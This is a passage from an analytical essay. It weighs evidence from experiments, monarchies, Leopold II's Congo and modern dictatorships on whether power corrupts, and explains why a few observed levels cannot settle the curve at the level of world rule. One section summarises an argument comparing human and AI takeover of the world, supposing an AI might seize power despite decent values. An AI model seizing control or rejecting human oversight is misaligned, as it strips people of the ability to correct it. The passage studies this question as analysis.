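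None of this shows that power causes misconduct. Rank and misconduct would also be correlated if unscrupulous people were more likely to be promoted, and the second premise has to rule this out. Only the experiments in these collections can do that, but many of them changed participants' sense of power without changing their actual power.

### Whether the powerful help less

Selfishness can also show up as a failure to help. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from experiments with 14,871 people, in which researchers gave some participants power or made them feel powerful. On average, power did not change how much people helped, gave or cooperated. Results differed little between participants who were assigned a powerful role and those who were asked to remember having power.

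The average combines very different results. When other people could see the good deed, powerful participants did more of it than powerless ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see it, they did less, by 0.37, though this second figure is uncertain and there may be no effect. Powerful people also responded well to appeals that mentioned what they themselves stood to gain (0.72) but not to appeals on behalf of others (−0.07). Each of these subgroups contains only six to thirteen effects. If the pattern is real, some of the generosity of powerful people depends on an audience whose opinion they care about, and a ruler without such an audience would lose that reason to be generous.

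In Zhu and colleagues' list of studies, more than a dozen effects are also listed as negative but have confidence intervals entirely above zero. An estimate has to lie inside its own interval, so either the sign or the interval is wrong. If the researchers corrected the signs but forgot to update the intervals, the reported average is unaffected. If the signs are wrong, power made people more helpful than the analysis suggests.

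Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, tested whether people would help someone, or prevent harm, when doing so could damage their own reputation. Across several experiments with 824 participants, people in high-power roles did this more often than people in high-status roles. In one experiment, they also did it more often than people with little power. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money in an anonymous dictator game.

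This counts somewhat against the view that powerful people are kind only for show. It fits the caffeine comparison better, because worry about reputation inhibits people, and losing that worry frees them to do good things that are unpopular as well as harmful things that benefit them. The money result is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the researchers measured how powerful these people felt and did not change it, so generous people may just feel more powerful.

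### Who changes most

If power releases what is already in a person, its effect should depend on the person. Bendahan and colleagues cite two studies that found this. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found that people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral is less central to their self-image, acted more selfishly when they received power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found a similar difference between people who treat relationships as an exchange of favours and people who feel responsible for others' needs. Giurge and colleagues note that power can make the second group more considerate than before.

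These studies are the best laboratory support for Yudkowsky's willingness to give control to particular people, because they suggest that good character can reverse the effect of power as well as reduce it. The honesty result is evidence against this. The results don't directly contradict each other, since someone can be honest on a questionnaire without caring much about being moral, and the students faced different temptations in different experiments. But anyone choosing whom to give power would have to know which trait gives protection, and so far one trait has failed and two have worked, all at very low levels of power.

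The kind of power also matters. A high position brings both power over other people and control over one's own life, and the paper *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes aggression and exploitation to power over others. If that is right, someone who is free of interference but commands nobody should show little of this harm. An agent that acts through machines and has no subordinates would then also be less prone to it, if the effect depends on having subordinates and not merely on being able to affect people.

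Giurge and colleagues report that Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) found more selfishness among more powerful players in a bargaining game, but that the effect shrank when the other player had no power at all. Powerful players may feel responsible for someone who is completely helpless. If so, more power does not always make people more selfish, even in the laboratory, and the exception occurs in the condition that most resembles absolute power.

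### Three steps and a few dollars

For a dose-response curve, the number of different doses matters as much as the number of participants. Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment had four conditions but only two values on each dimension: one or three followers, and three or four options. Two of the conditions can't be ranked because one had more followers and the other more options, so the four conditions form only three steps. Their second experiment also had three steps. Kipnis's experiment had two, as did Mead and colleagues', in which participants in the "boss" role rated their own power at 63 out of 100 on average and those with equal control rated theirs at 55. Studies of organisations include many ranks but summarise them with a single correlation, which treats each rank as adding the same amount.

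Leaders in the money games could not lose their positions or be punished for their choices, and all had the same amount of time to think. Accountability, security and speed therefore did not vary in the games, and the hypothetical agent would differ from most people who hold power today in all three.

The harms were tiny. In the first experiment, the ordinary selfish choice cost a lone follower $3.36, or three followers $1.12 each. The leader kept most of what the followers lost, so the group was only 56 cents poorer. In the second experiment, the points were worth less, and a leader who chose the harshest option in all five rounds of the last stage gained $15 and cost each follower $6. Mead and colleagues measured no harm because their group task never took place. Their participants only rated statements, including one that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's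 idea.

The followers had not earned this money or brought it with them either, so a selfish leader left them with a smaller gift. The lowest possible payment in the first experiment went to a follower alone with a leader who chose the very antisocial option, and that follower still gained $1.12 in about a quarter of an hour.

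## Rulers with few checks: the highest levels observed

In the money games, a leader could take at most a few dollars from one follower. Kings and dictators have taken land, labour and lives, and far fewer people could stop them than could stop a manager. These rulers' records are the best evidence about the highest levels of power observed. But no researcher picked the rulers at random, so the second premise, that the harm comes from power and not from who obtains it, is much harder to test on them than on students.

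Hereditary monarchy comes closest to an experiment, because a king's eldest son usually got the throne regardless of his ability or desire to rule.

### Kings by accident of birth

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs who ruled 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They started from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT, who had graded each ruler's intellect a century earlier using historians' accounts. Woods judged 123 rulers capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how well each country did during the reign, and the two grades were closely correlated. The correlation alone proves little, because Woods gave both grades, and a historian who knows that a reign ended in disaster may conclude that the king was incapable.

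Ottinger and Voigtländer got around this problem by using rulers' inbreeding. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins, 12.5 per cent for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 per cent for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.36 per cent because their ancestors had also married relatives for generations. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 per cent. Woods called him "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere", and the country prospered.

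Inbreeding lowers mental ability on average, but royal families did not know this, so they could not have considered it when arranging marriages. If countries did worse under more inbred kings, the kings were probably the reason. Woods believed that royal intermarriage produced better rulers, so any bias in his grades should have hidden the effect. But families may have married their cousins when the country was already in trouble, so Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations. The results barely changed.

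An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's inbreeding reduced his state's territory by about 5 per cent and its urban population by 4 per cent over a reign. Attributing this effect to the ruler's ability gives an estimate that a king one standard deviation more able gained his state 16 per cent more territory and 14 per cent more urban population.

They then tested whether this depended on the ruler's power. They used the Polity scale to score the limits on each ruler five to ten years before the reign began, so that the ruler could not have caused them. Among rulers who faced no substantial limits, one standard deviation more ability was associated with 14 per cent more territory and 16 per cent more urban population. Among rulers constrained by parliaments or similar bodies, the estimate was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. Before 1600, England's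 fortunes followed the ability of its monarchs about as closely as those of France and Spain did, but the relationship disappeared once Parliament had grown stronger.

The size of this difference is uncertain because the comparison rests on 206 reigns and, as Ottinger and Voigtländer acknowledge, inbreeding predicts ability less reliably when the sample is divided by constraints. A simpler regression that leaves out ability shows the same pattern but exaggerates it. Taken literally, it implies that constrained states gained territory when their kings were more inbred, which is hard to explain.

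Still, it is fairly clear that the fewer checks a ruler faced, the more his own qualities mattered, for better or worse. This resembles the comparison of power to caffeine, which brings out what is already there. It also suggests that harm need not rise steadily with power, and that outcomes may instead vary more in both directions. Modern growth figures fit this pattern. *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup, 2020) reports that between 1950 and 2016 income per person grew by an average of 1.8 per cent a year in autocracies and 2.4 per cent in democracies. The averages are close, but growth varied more in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points compared with 4.6 in democracies. If removing checks widens the range of outcomes, the choice of ruler matters more as his power grows.

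The study of monarchs cannot show that power made anybody morally worse. Woods left moral traits out of his grades for intellect as far as he could, and the outcomes don't measure morality either. Seizing a neighbour's province raised a king's score, so a clever but brutal king would look successful. Nearly everyone in the data also held a crown, so the study can't show how the same heirs would have behaved without one. Their younger brothers, who grew up in the same palaces and never ruled, would make a better comparison. Woods also graded hundreds of royals for moral qualities, so a rough version of that study may be possible. But it would run into Acton's problem, because a prince who decides nothing important leaves few crimes for a historian to find.

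### One man, two countries

Leopold II ruled two places with different checks on his power. He was king of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment". In Belgium, living conditions improved and Leopold was revered. In the Congo, his officials and the companies to which he had granted land forced villagers to collect wild rubber. The British consul Roger Casement investigated in 1903 and described how Leopold's representatives mutilated and murdered people to keep up production. Casement and Engohahe's *Victims of Belgian Congo Atrocities* includes testimony from his report, which an independent commission upheld in 1905.

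Leopold had real power in Belgium, where he twice removed governments because he disapproved of their policies. But he needed broad support there, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks this explains the contrast with the Congo. In his *selectorate theory*, every leader wants to stay in power and must therefore satisfy a *winning coalition*, the people whose support he cannot do without. A leader with a large coalition can best please it with things that everyone enjoys, such as security and sound economic policy, while a leader with a small one can pay off its members directly and do what he likes with the rest of the money. Leopold's coalition was fairly large in Belgium and tiny in the Congo.

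Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, so differences in upbringing, intelligence, age or character can't explain why his rule was worse in the Congo. His case is some of the best historical evidence that the position matters as well as the person who holds it.

But Leopold's case also counts against the idea that power works by changing a person's character. If owning the Congo had made him crueller, he would have been crueller in Brussels too. Instead, he seems to have behaved tolerably towards Belgians for the 23 years in which his agents were brutalising the Congolese. His aims seem to have stayed the same while his opportunities differed. The money games also left open whether power changes character or only opportunity, since leaders with more power could win larger prizes and exploit others at lower cost.

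Neither explanation is reassuring for someone choosing a person to copy. A committee that examined Leopold in 1884 would have seen a monarch who had worked within a constitution for 19 years, and it would have learned very little from that record about how he would rule the Congo.

The comparison does not control for several other differences. Leopold never visited the Congo, so he did not have to watch what happened there. The Congolese were foreigners whom he and his agents regarded as an inferior race. Demand for rubber rose sharply in the 1890s, and nothing in Belgium offered him comparable profits from forced labour. He could also design the Congo's government to suit himself, whereas he had inherited Belgium's constitution.

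Bueno de Mesquita tests the role of racism by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, but he too relied on a small coalition and looted the state. Racism was therefore not necessary for plunder, though it may well have made Leopold's agents more willing to maim people. Mobutu also had income from copper and foreign aid, so his case does not show whether the looting resulted from the lack of checks or the temptation of easy money.

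Foreign outrage and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to give up the colony in 1908, and an elected government took over. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, found that the violence continued in the Aruwimi district in the north. It should have fallen quickly if one man's unchecked power had been the main cause. In April 1910, a district commissioner named Lund led an operation against several villages and reportedly massacred 167 men, women and children. Many of Leopold's officials had stayed on, private companies kept their concessions, and forced labour, though now illegal, was still routine. Similar abuses occurred in the neighbouring French Congo, which belonged to a republic.

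One explanation is that the rubber business caused much of the harm, whoever was in charge. Lowes and Montero provide some support for this in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, which compares places on either side of the arbitrary borders of the rubber concessions in the north of the Free State. Leopold ruled both sides, but people inside the former concessions have significantly worse education, wealth and health.

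Another explanation is that power over the Congolese remained as unchecked as before. The Belgian government answered to Belgian voters, who included no Congolese villagers. Checks on a ruler mainly protect the people who can use them, as selectorate theory would predict. A world ruler who had to answer to a small committee might treat its members very well without treating anyone else better.

### Years in office

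Length of rule is one dimension of the dose of power, and it varies widely among dictators. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) compared annual growth in income per person with how long the current ruler had been in office, using data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They controlled for investment, trade, schooling and other causes of growth. Each additional year in office was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.13 percentage points lower. By a ruler's twentieth year, this would amount to about 2.6 points, more than the average growth rate in the sample.

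The effect did not appear in oil-producing countries, where a ruler can rely on oil revenue and has less need to extract money from the rest of the economy. It was also absent in countries with a long history as states, perhaps because older institutions restrained their rulers.

Papaioannou and van Zanden could not determine whether the damage accumulates steadily or speeds up. One regression used a leader's years in office and another used the square of that number, and both fitted about equally well. In the first, growth is 2.6 points lower after 20 years and 5.3 points lower after 40. In the second, it is 1.7 and 6.7 points lower. Only twelve leaders in the region lasted more than thirty years, so there is little evidence for the long tenures where the two estimates differ most.

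An old dictator might govern badly for several reasons, most of them unrelated to his morals. As he ages, he has fewer years left to profit from a growing economy, so he may take more now. His officials are afraid to bring him bad news, and because he knows this, he stops trusting them and makes decisions with increasingly poor information. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014) added another possible reason, a change in the ruler's personality that they call the "winner effect", only in the version that a journal published two years later. Growth figures cannot separate these causes, because a dictator whom everyone lies to could ruin his country without becoming any more selfish.

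Long-serving rulers are also an unusual group. Nyrup found that only autocrats who face constraints are punished for a severe recession, so unconstrained ones can do badly and still stay in office for decades. He therefore compared each autocrat with himself at different times. The economy did better when a strong ruling elite or an organised civil society constrained the autocrat, but infant mortality and school enrolment improved only when the constraint came from civil society. A ruling elite apparently restrained its leader for its own benefit, which again suggests that checks protect the people who hold them.

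Sharing power with a party or legislature seems to matter a lot even in autocracies. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separated institutionalised autocracies, which had strong institutions, from personalist ones, where one person or a small group held power. Between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. They found a similar pattern using other measures and after adjusting for earlier economic trends. They link the slower growth to some combination of low investment, poor public services and conflict, but warn that causal claims based on comparisons between countries need caution.

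### Hubris in elected leaders

Economists can only guess at a ruler's state of mind from what happens to his country. David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson tried to study it more directly. In a 2009 assessment of the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years, they argued that some had developed a "hubris syndrome" in office, with exaggerated self-confidence, recklessness and contempt for other people's advice. Owen told The Psychologist that it affects people whose personalities were normal before. If he is right, power causes the syndrome, rather than attracting people who already have it.

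*Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* (Selten, 2023) describes how hubris syndrome is diagnosed. Owen and Davidson listed fourteen symptoms. Nine overlap with existing personality disorders, such as narcissism. The other five are unique to the syndrome and include speaking of oneself as "we", identifying completely with the nation, and being so sure that a policy is morally right that one ignores its cost. For a diagnosis, a leader needs at least three of the fourteen, including one of the unique ones.

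According to The Independent, the prime ministers who met the standard were Lloyd George, Chamberlain, Thatcher and Blair, and one American president also met it. Fewer than forty people held either office during that century, so roughly one in seven met the standard. Most apparently governed a powerful country without developing the syndrome, although all of them faced legislatures, courts and voters.

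Selten wants psychiatrists to take the diagnosis seriously but acknowledges its problems. Leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to agree to an examination, so nobody has interviewed them or tested whether different psychiatrists would reach the same diagnosis. It is also hard to rule out a long-standing narcissistic personality. Hindsight can bias the diagnosis too, because recklessness is one of the symptoms and a gamble looks more reckless if it fails.

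Researchers have also analysed speeches and found that leaders with the syndrome used "we" more often relative to "I". This is weaker support than it sounds, because speaking as "we" is one of the symptoms, so leaders who do it are more likely to receive the diagnosis.

It is also unclear whether the change is permanent. In a lecture, Owen (2010) said that the syndrome "tends to fade as power passes away from the individual", but according to Selten, anecdotal evidence suggests that the lack of self-criticism often persists. If Owen is right, the fading is evidence that the office caused the change, because lifelong narcissism would not fade when a leader lost power. But this would be little help with a ruler who never has to leave office. Yudkowsky's loan of the keys to the universe would also be riskier, because the borrower would have to decide to return them while he still had the syndrome.

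Selten thinks the Habsburgs and Romanovs did not regard power as an achievement to be proud of, because they were born to it. If hubris comes partly from pride in winning power, a person who is handed authority, as a chosen human imitation would be, might be less prone to hubris than someone who had to fight for power.

### Who gets to the top

Most dictators fought for power. If one person in a hundred were ruthless, and ruthless people were fifty times as likely as others to become dictators, about a third of dictators would be ruthless even if power had never changed anybody. These figures are invented, but they show how the record of autocrats could look terrible even if the second premise is false.

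The comparison between rulers and everyone else therefore has two parts. Let *Y*₁ be how badly a person behaves with power, and *Y*₀ how badly the same person behaves without it. Then, taking averages,

*Y*₁ (rulers) − *Y*₀ (others) = [*Y*₁ (rulers) − *Y*₀ (rulers)] + [*Y*₀ (rulers) − *Y*₀ (others)].

The gap in behaviour between rulers and other people combines the effect of power on those who got it with selection, the difference that would have existed anyway. Suppose rulers score 70 out of 100 for bad behaviour and other people score 20. If the rulers would have scored 55 as private citizens, power added 15 points to the gap and selection accounts for the other 35. Historians can observe how rulers and other people behaved, but not how the same rulers would have behaved as private citizens.

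Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to the future in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asks whether it would be worse for a person to seize control of the world with the help of AI or for an AI system to seize it. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. But most people would never try to take over the world, so the comparison should be between the kind of person who would try and the kind of AI system that would.

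Knowing that a takeover has happened is a reason to expect worse of whoever carried it out, whether AI or human. If an AI system seizes power, its developers must have failed to make it accept human control, and they may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson thinks the second failure does not follow from the first, since a system could have decent values and take over to pursue them. He expects humans who seize power to be much worse than most people, because people differ enormously in how kind they are and those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI system. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though Forethought describes his piece as a rough research note.

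Davidson allows that such a person might behave better once his position was secure, because he would have less to gain from hurting others. Otherwise, his case against human rulers rests largely on the kind of people who would become rulers, and does not depend on power corrupting them.

That is why it applies only partly to human imitations. If a careful group chose to copy someone because she was kind and did not want to rule, the copy would not have gained its position by being ruthless. The second bracket would shrink and might become negative, since she would be better than the average person. Dearnaley's argument from the record of autocrats would then be much weaker.

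If holding great power makes people worse, it could do so even to someone who never sought it. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, honest leaders also became worse. We can't tell from historical records how large the effect would be in an unusually good person, because such people have so rarely had that much power.

In practice, some selection would probably return. The candidates might be volunteers, and someone eager to have her copy run the world is a worrying choice. The people who control the project might also pick themselves or their friends, and they would have won their own positions through competition.

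Good intentions would not be enough either. Bueno de Mesquita believes that Mao Zedong wanted to improve the lives of the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed between 20 and 45 million people, according to estimates Nyrup cites. This is closer to what Ottinger and Voigtländer found, that a ruler's faults do far more damage when nobody can overrule him. It is not strictly an example of the self-serving behaviour that the argument from small power predicts.

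### What no ruler has had

None of these rulers governed the whole world. Europe's monarchs took territory from other states, and Leopold lost the Congo partly because outsiders learned what he was doing there and objected. A global ruler would have no other states to conquer, but there would also be no outsiders to condemn him or shelter people who fled.

None of them was secure either. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, about 11 per cent of rulers lost power each year, so a new ruler had roughly an even chance of losing it within six years. They found no sign that the risk fell the longer a ruler stayed in office. Whether this insecurity caused some of the cruelty is a separate question.

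These rulers all depended on other people. Dictators needed officials to tell them what was happening, even when they could not trust the answers. Leopold needed soldiers, traders and local chiefs, and his state was weak outside its stations. The Aruwimi district was about twice the size of Belgium, and in 1908 its commissioner tried to control it through fourteen posts, each under a single European. Van Oost and Henriet describe the state's authority beyond such posts as "nominal rather than effective", and many villagers avoided its officials by moving away.

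## Why a few levels of power cannot fix the rest of the curve

The argument's third premise is that beyond the observed range, the effect of power keeps its direction and does not fade. The effect might instead flatten out as power increases, or reverse once a person in power has nothing left to fear. Observations of students and rulers alone can hardly settle which is true. They cover only a few levels of power, and many different curves could fit those levels, whatever the psychology involved.

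### Inside and outside the data

An estimate for a dose between two observed ones is an *interpolation*. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, show why it is safer than extrapolation by imagining that we know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, and want to estimate how much they would receive after two or four. If the curve rises too high between one and three, it has to come back down to meet the figure for three. There is no figure beyond three for the curve to meet, so a single bend can make the estimate for four much higher or lower. Bendahan and colleagues' experiments have the same gap, because their leaders had either one follower or three.

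With one variable, such as the number of followers, the lowest and highest observed values mark the border between interpolation and extrapolation. With two or more, the border is the edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between any two points in the region. A rubber band stretched around nails in a cork board traces the edge of the nails' convex hull.

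A case can fall outside the hull even if each of its values is ordinary. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. Many countries have been autocracies, but none resembled Canada closely enough in infant mortality, openness to trade and the other characteristics they measured. They then imagined switching every full democracy in their data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one country and one year at a time. Only 28.4 per cent of these 5,814 cases fell inside the hull. Research on power has similar gaps. Students in the money games could not lose their positions, and Mao governed about 900 million people, but nobody has governed that many people from a position that safe.

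King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, also proved how far apart two predictions can drift. Suppose two formulas, *g*₁ and *g*₂, fit the data about equally well, so that they give nearly the same response at a dose *x*₀ in the middle of the data. Suppose also that neither curve is ever steeper than some limit, *L*₁ for one and *L*₂ for the other. At any other dose *x*, the gap between their predictions is then, to a close approximation, no larger than

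|*g*₁(*x*) − *g*₂(*x*)| ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × |*x* − *x*₀|.

Each curve can rise or fall from the shared value by at most its steepest slope times the distance, and the gap is widest if one rises while the other falls. This gap measures *model dependence*, the degree to which a prediction comes from the chosen formula and not from the data. The proof shows that two formulas can disagree more as the distance from the data grows, though they don't have to. At a great distance, there are no observations we can use to choose between them.

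A formula based on American data might estimate quite well how much a president's approval drops when inflation rises by 2 percentage points. The same formula will also produce a figure for a rise of 200 points, but the usual margin of error doesn't include the risk that the formula is wrong that far outside the data, because statisticians calculate the margin on the assumption that the formula is right.

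### How strict the border should be

*A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (Sambanis and Michaelides, 2008) argues that the hull test is too severe for many data sets in political science. In simulations where extrapolation posed no danger, the test still often flagged a problem. It did so more often when there were fewer cases relative to the number of variables.

King and Zeng (2009) replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*. They reran the simulations and found that the nearest comparable case was farther away when there were fewer cases or more variables, so they considered the alarms correct. They also rejected their critics' definition of extrapolation, under which a prediction is safe if the wider population could have produced such a case.

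King and Zeng imagine researchers who have observed a variable only at 0, 1 and 3 and want a prediction for the value 200. If the three values came from a Poisson distribution, which statisticians often use for counts, then any whole number from zero upwards is possible and the critics could treat 200 as covered. But researchers almost never know the distribution. Even if they did, they would have to assume that the formula stays smooth and stable all the way to 200, which King and Zeng call "a heroic assumption indeed". They end with Mark Twain, who noticed that the lower Mississippi was shortening by 1.3 miles a year and calculated that in 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long.

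King and Zeng concede that the critics' definition can be reasonable for someone who is sure of the population and the formula, and sure that the formula still holds in the new case. Nobody is sure of any of these for unlimited authority. The critics have a better case at shorter distances from the data, as an example with real figures shows.

### Three curves through two points

In the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders with three options had a 39 per cent probability of choosing selfishly if they had one follower and 61 per cent if they had three. Let *n* be the number of followers and ln *n* its natural logarithm, which rises by 1.10 every time *n* triples. Let Φ be the function that a *probit* model uses to turn an index into a probability. An index of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent and −1 gives 16 per cent. Here are three possible curves.

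- Straight: *P* = Φ(−0.279 + 0.509 ln *n*)
- Ceiling: *P* = 0.39 + 0.26 (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + 0.364)
- Bent: *P* = Φ(−0.279 + 0.618 ln *n* − 0.1 (ln *n*)²)

With one follower, both ln *n* and *n* − 1 are zero, so all three formulas give 39 per cent. With three followers, they all give 61 per cent. The table shows their results for other numbers of followers.

| Followers | Straight | Ceiling | Bent |
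|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% | 54% |
| 3 (observed) | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| 10 | 81% | 64% | 73% |
| 100 | 98% | 65% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 65% | 22% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 65% | 0% |

The same two observations are therefore compatible with a leader of all humanity being certain to act selfishly, being about as selfish as a student with three followers, or not being selfish at all. The bent curve peaks at 75 per cent with about 22 followers and falls back to 39 per cent by about 480.

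Two observations can fix only two numbers in a formula. The straight curve has two, its starting point and its slope. The ceiling curve also needs a height for the ceiling, and the bent curve needs a strength for the bend. Both of those values are invented. Any ceiling above 61 per cent would fit equally well if the curve approached it at a suitable rate. The straight curve is also an assumption, even though it has no invented values, because two observations cannot show that the relationship is straight.

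Curves that nearly agree at one level of power can also diverge at higher levels. At 100 followers, the ceiling and bent curves are only 2 percentage points apart, but the bent curve falls sharply soon after.

The choice of curve hardly matters very near the data. The three curves differ by about 4 points at four followers, which is an extrapolation, and by about 5 points at two followers, which is an interpolation. Sambanis and Michaelides would be right to object if someone rejected the estimate for four followers only because it lies outside the hull, and King and Zeng agree that points just outside the hull are less of a problem than distant ones.

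Eight billion followers lies beyond the upper end of the observed range by about 20 times the range's width on the logarithmic scale, and by about four billion times its width on a plain count. Two observations also can't determine which scale to use.

Even the two observed figures depend partly on a formula, a probit model in which extra followers shift the index by the same amount whether the leader has three options or four. When Bendahan and colleagues relaxed this assumption, they found weak evidence (p < .10) that followers mattered more when the fourth option was available. If so, followers mattered less than the model implies when the leader had only three options, and the curve between one follower and three is flatter than it looks.

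The repetition by Giurge and colleagues found a nearly flat curve, with 24 per cent of leaders choosing selfishly with one follower and 26 per cent with three. A difference that small could easily be chance. Yet a straight probit curve through those two figures gives about 33 per cent at 100 followers and about 73 per cent at eight billion. If the dose rises enough, any straight curve that slopes upwards even slightly approaches 100 per cent, and any that slopes downwards approaches zero. Most of the prediction about a world ruler therefore comes from the assumption that the curve is straight.

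### Why more students would not help

With about 40 leaders in each condition, each of the two observed percentages has a standard error of roughly 8 points. A million leaders in each condition would reduce that to about a twentieth of a point. This precision would be useful because the two experiments disagree about the percentages. But all three curves pass through both points, so neither a larger sample nor more sophisticated statistics would help researchers choose among them. King and Zeng call the search for a better model in this situation "simply futile" without better data, better theory or a different question.

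Testing more levels of power would help, but only up to the highest level tested. An experiment with leaders of 10, 100 and 1,000 followers could distinguish between these three curves. At the first experiment's default rate of $10.64 per follower, forty leaders with 1,000 followers each would cost about $425,000, not counting the leaders' pay. The result would apply only to groups of up to about a thousand, and someone could then draw three new curves that match up to a thousand followers and separate at a million.

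Data on historical rulers cannot simply fill in the upper part of the curve. Mao differed from a student leader on several dimensions of power, not only in the number of people he governed. The responses also differ, and nobody has found a way to measure the growth of a national economy on the same scale as a choice to take 60 points from a classmate.

King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, write that when a question lies too far from the data, a researcher can report the uncertainty, collect observations nearer to the case, ask a question closer to the data, or rely on theory. A closer question here would be how a copied person would behave as the head of a large company with a board above her, which is much closer to existing evidence than how she would behave as ruler of the world.

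### Extrapolating from causes

A well-supported theory can make predictions credible where there are no data. King and Zeng retell a story from the political scientist James Morrow, whose college friend speculated about what the universe and his car would look like if light travelled at 30 miles an hour. Nobody had studied light anywhere near that slow, but Morrow found the speculation credible because it relied on general relativity, which other evidence strongly supported. In 1999 the physicist Lene Hau slowed light to 38 miles an hour in her laboratory.

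Bendahan and colleagues have a theory of why power corrupts, and it shows how far psychology is from that standard. In their model, a leader who takes more than a social norm allows gains some amount *g* from each further step but also feels some discomfort *d*(*p*), which depends on her power *p*. She breaks the norm if

*d*(*p*) < *g*.

The researchers assume that discomfort falls as power rises. If it falls towards zero in everybody, all leaders eventually break the norm, as on the straight curve. If it settles above *g* in some people, they never break it, and the curve has a ceiling. The response can't reverse, because discomfort would have to grow with power at some point. So the theory excludes the bent curve only by assuming the third premise. The experiments measured choices, not discomfort, so they cannot show how *d*(*p*) changes even between one follower and three.

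The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied how scientists extrapolate when they understand some of the causes but have no theory as reliable as relativity. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book on the subject, *Across the Boundaries*. The crudest method it discusses is *simple induction*, which assumes that a result carries over to a new population unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Dearnaley extrapolates from autocrats and Yudkowsky from a decent man with little power, and both forecasts come close to simple induction.

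To do better, a researcher needs evidence that the same causes operate in both populations. Steel calls the difficulty of getting this evidence the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers extrapolate because they can't study the target population directly, but showing that it resembles the population they did study seems to require knowing the target so well that they would no longer need to extrapolate.

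Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, and his main example is aflatoxins, poisons that come from mould on spoiled food. They cause cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice. People who had consumed them also had more liver cancer, but many carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Feeding aflatoxins to volunteers would have been unethical, so researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. Mice were extremely good at neutralizing a dangerous product of that process, while rats and humans were not. In rat liver cells, this product attached to DNA and caused a particular mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice were.

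According to Steel, the researchers only had to compare the species at a late stage that any effect must pass through, rather than trace every step from poison to tumour in a living person. If the species are alike at that stage, earlier differences do not matter. *Models and mechanisms* also proposes this method, as a way to justify extrapolation despite causal differences and limited knowledge of the target.

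For power, the late stage might be the discomfort a person feels at hurting someone for gain. Psychologists could measure this discomfort in students, managers and ministers, and if it declined steadily from one group to the next, they would learn more than they do from choices about points. But the aflatoxin researchers had human cells to examine, while psychologists cannot measure anything in a holder of unlimited authority because none exists.

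Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method often fails in this situation. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. Suppose free bed nets treated with insecticide reduce malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do the same in another. People there might use them as fishing nets. If nobody in the second region has ever received a net, existing statistics about the region cannot show what people would do with one.

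Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking local people how they would use the nets. He warns that these people may be overconfident about their own future behaviour or have a reason to misreport it. Wyeth's belief that he would not exploit his own emulation is the same kind of evidence, because he is predicting what he would do in a position he has never held. It deserves some weight, but both warnings apply more strongly to a candidate for unlimited authority, who may sincerely misjudge herself and, if she wants the position, has a strong reason to say she would use it well.

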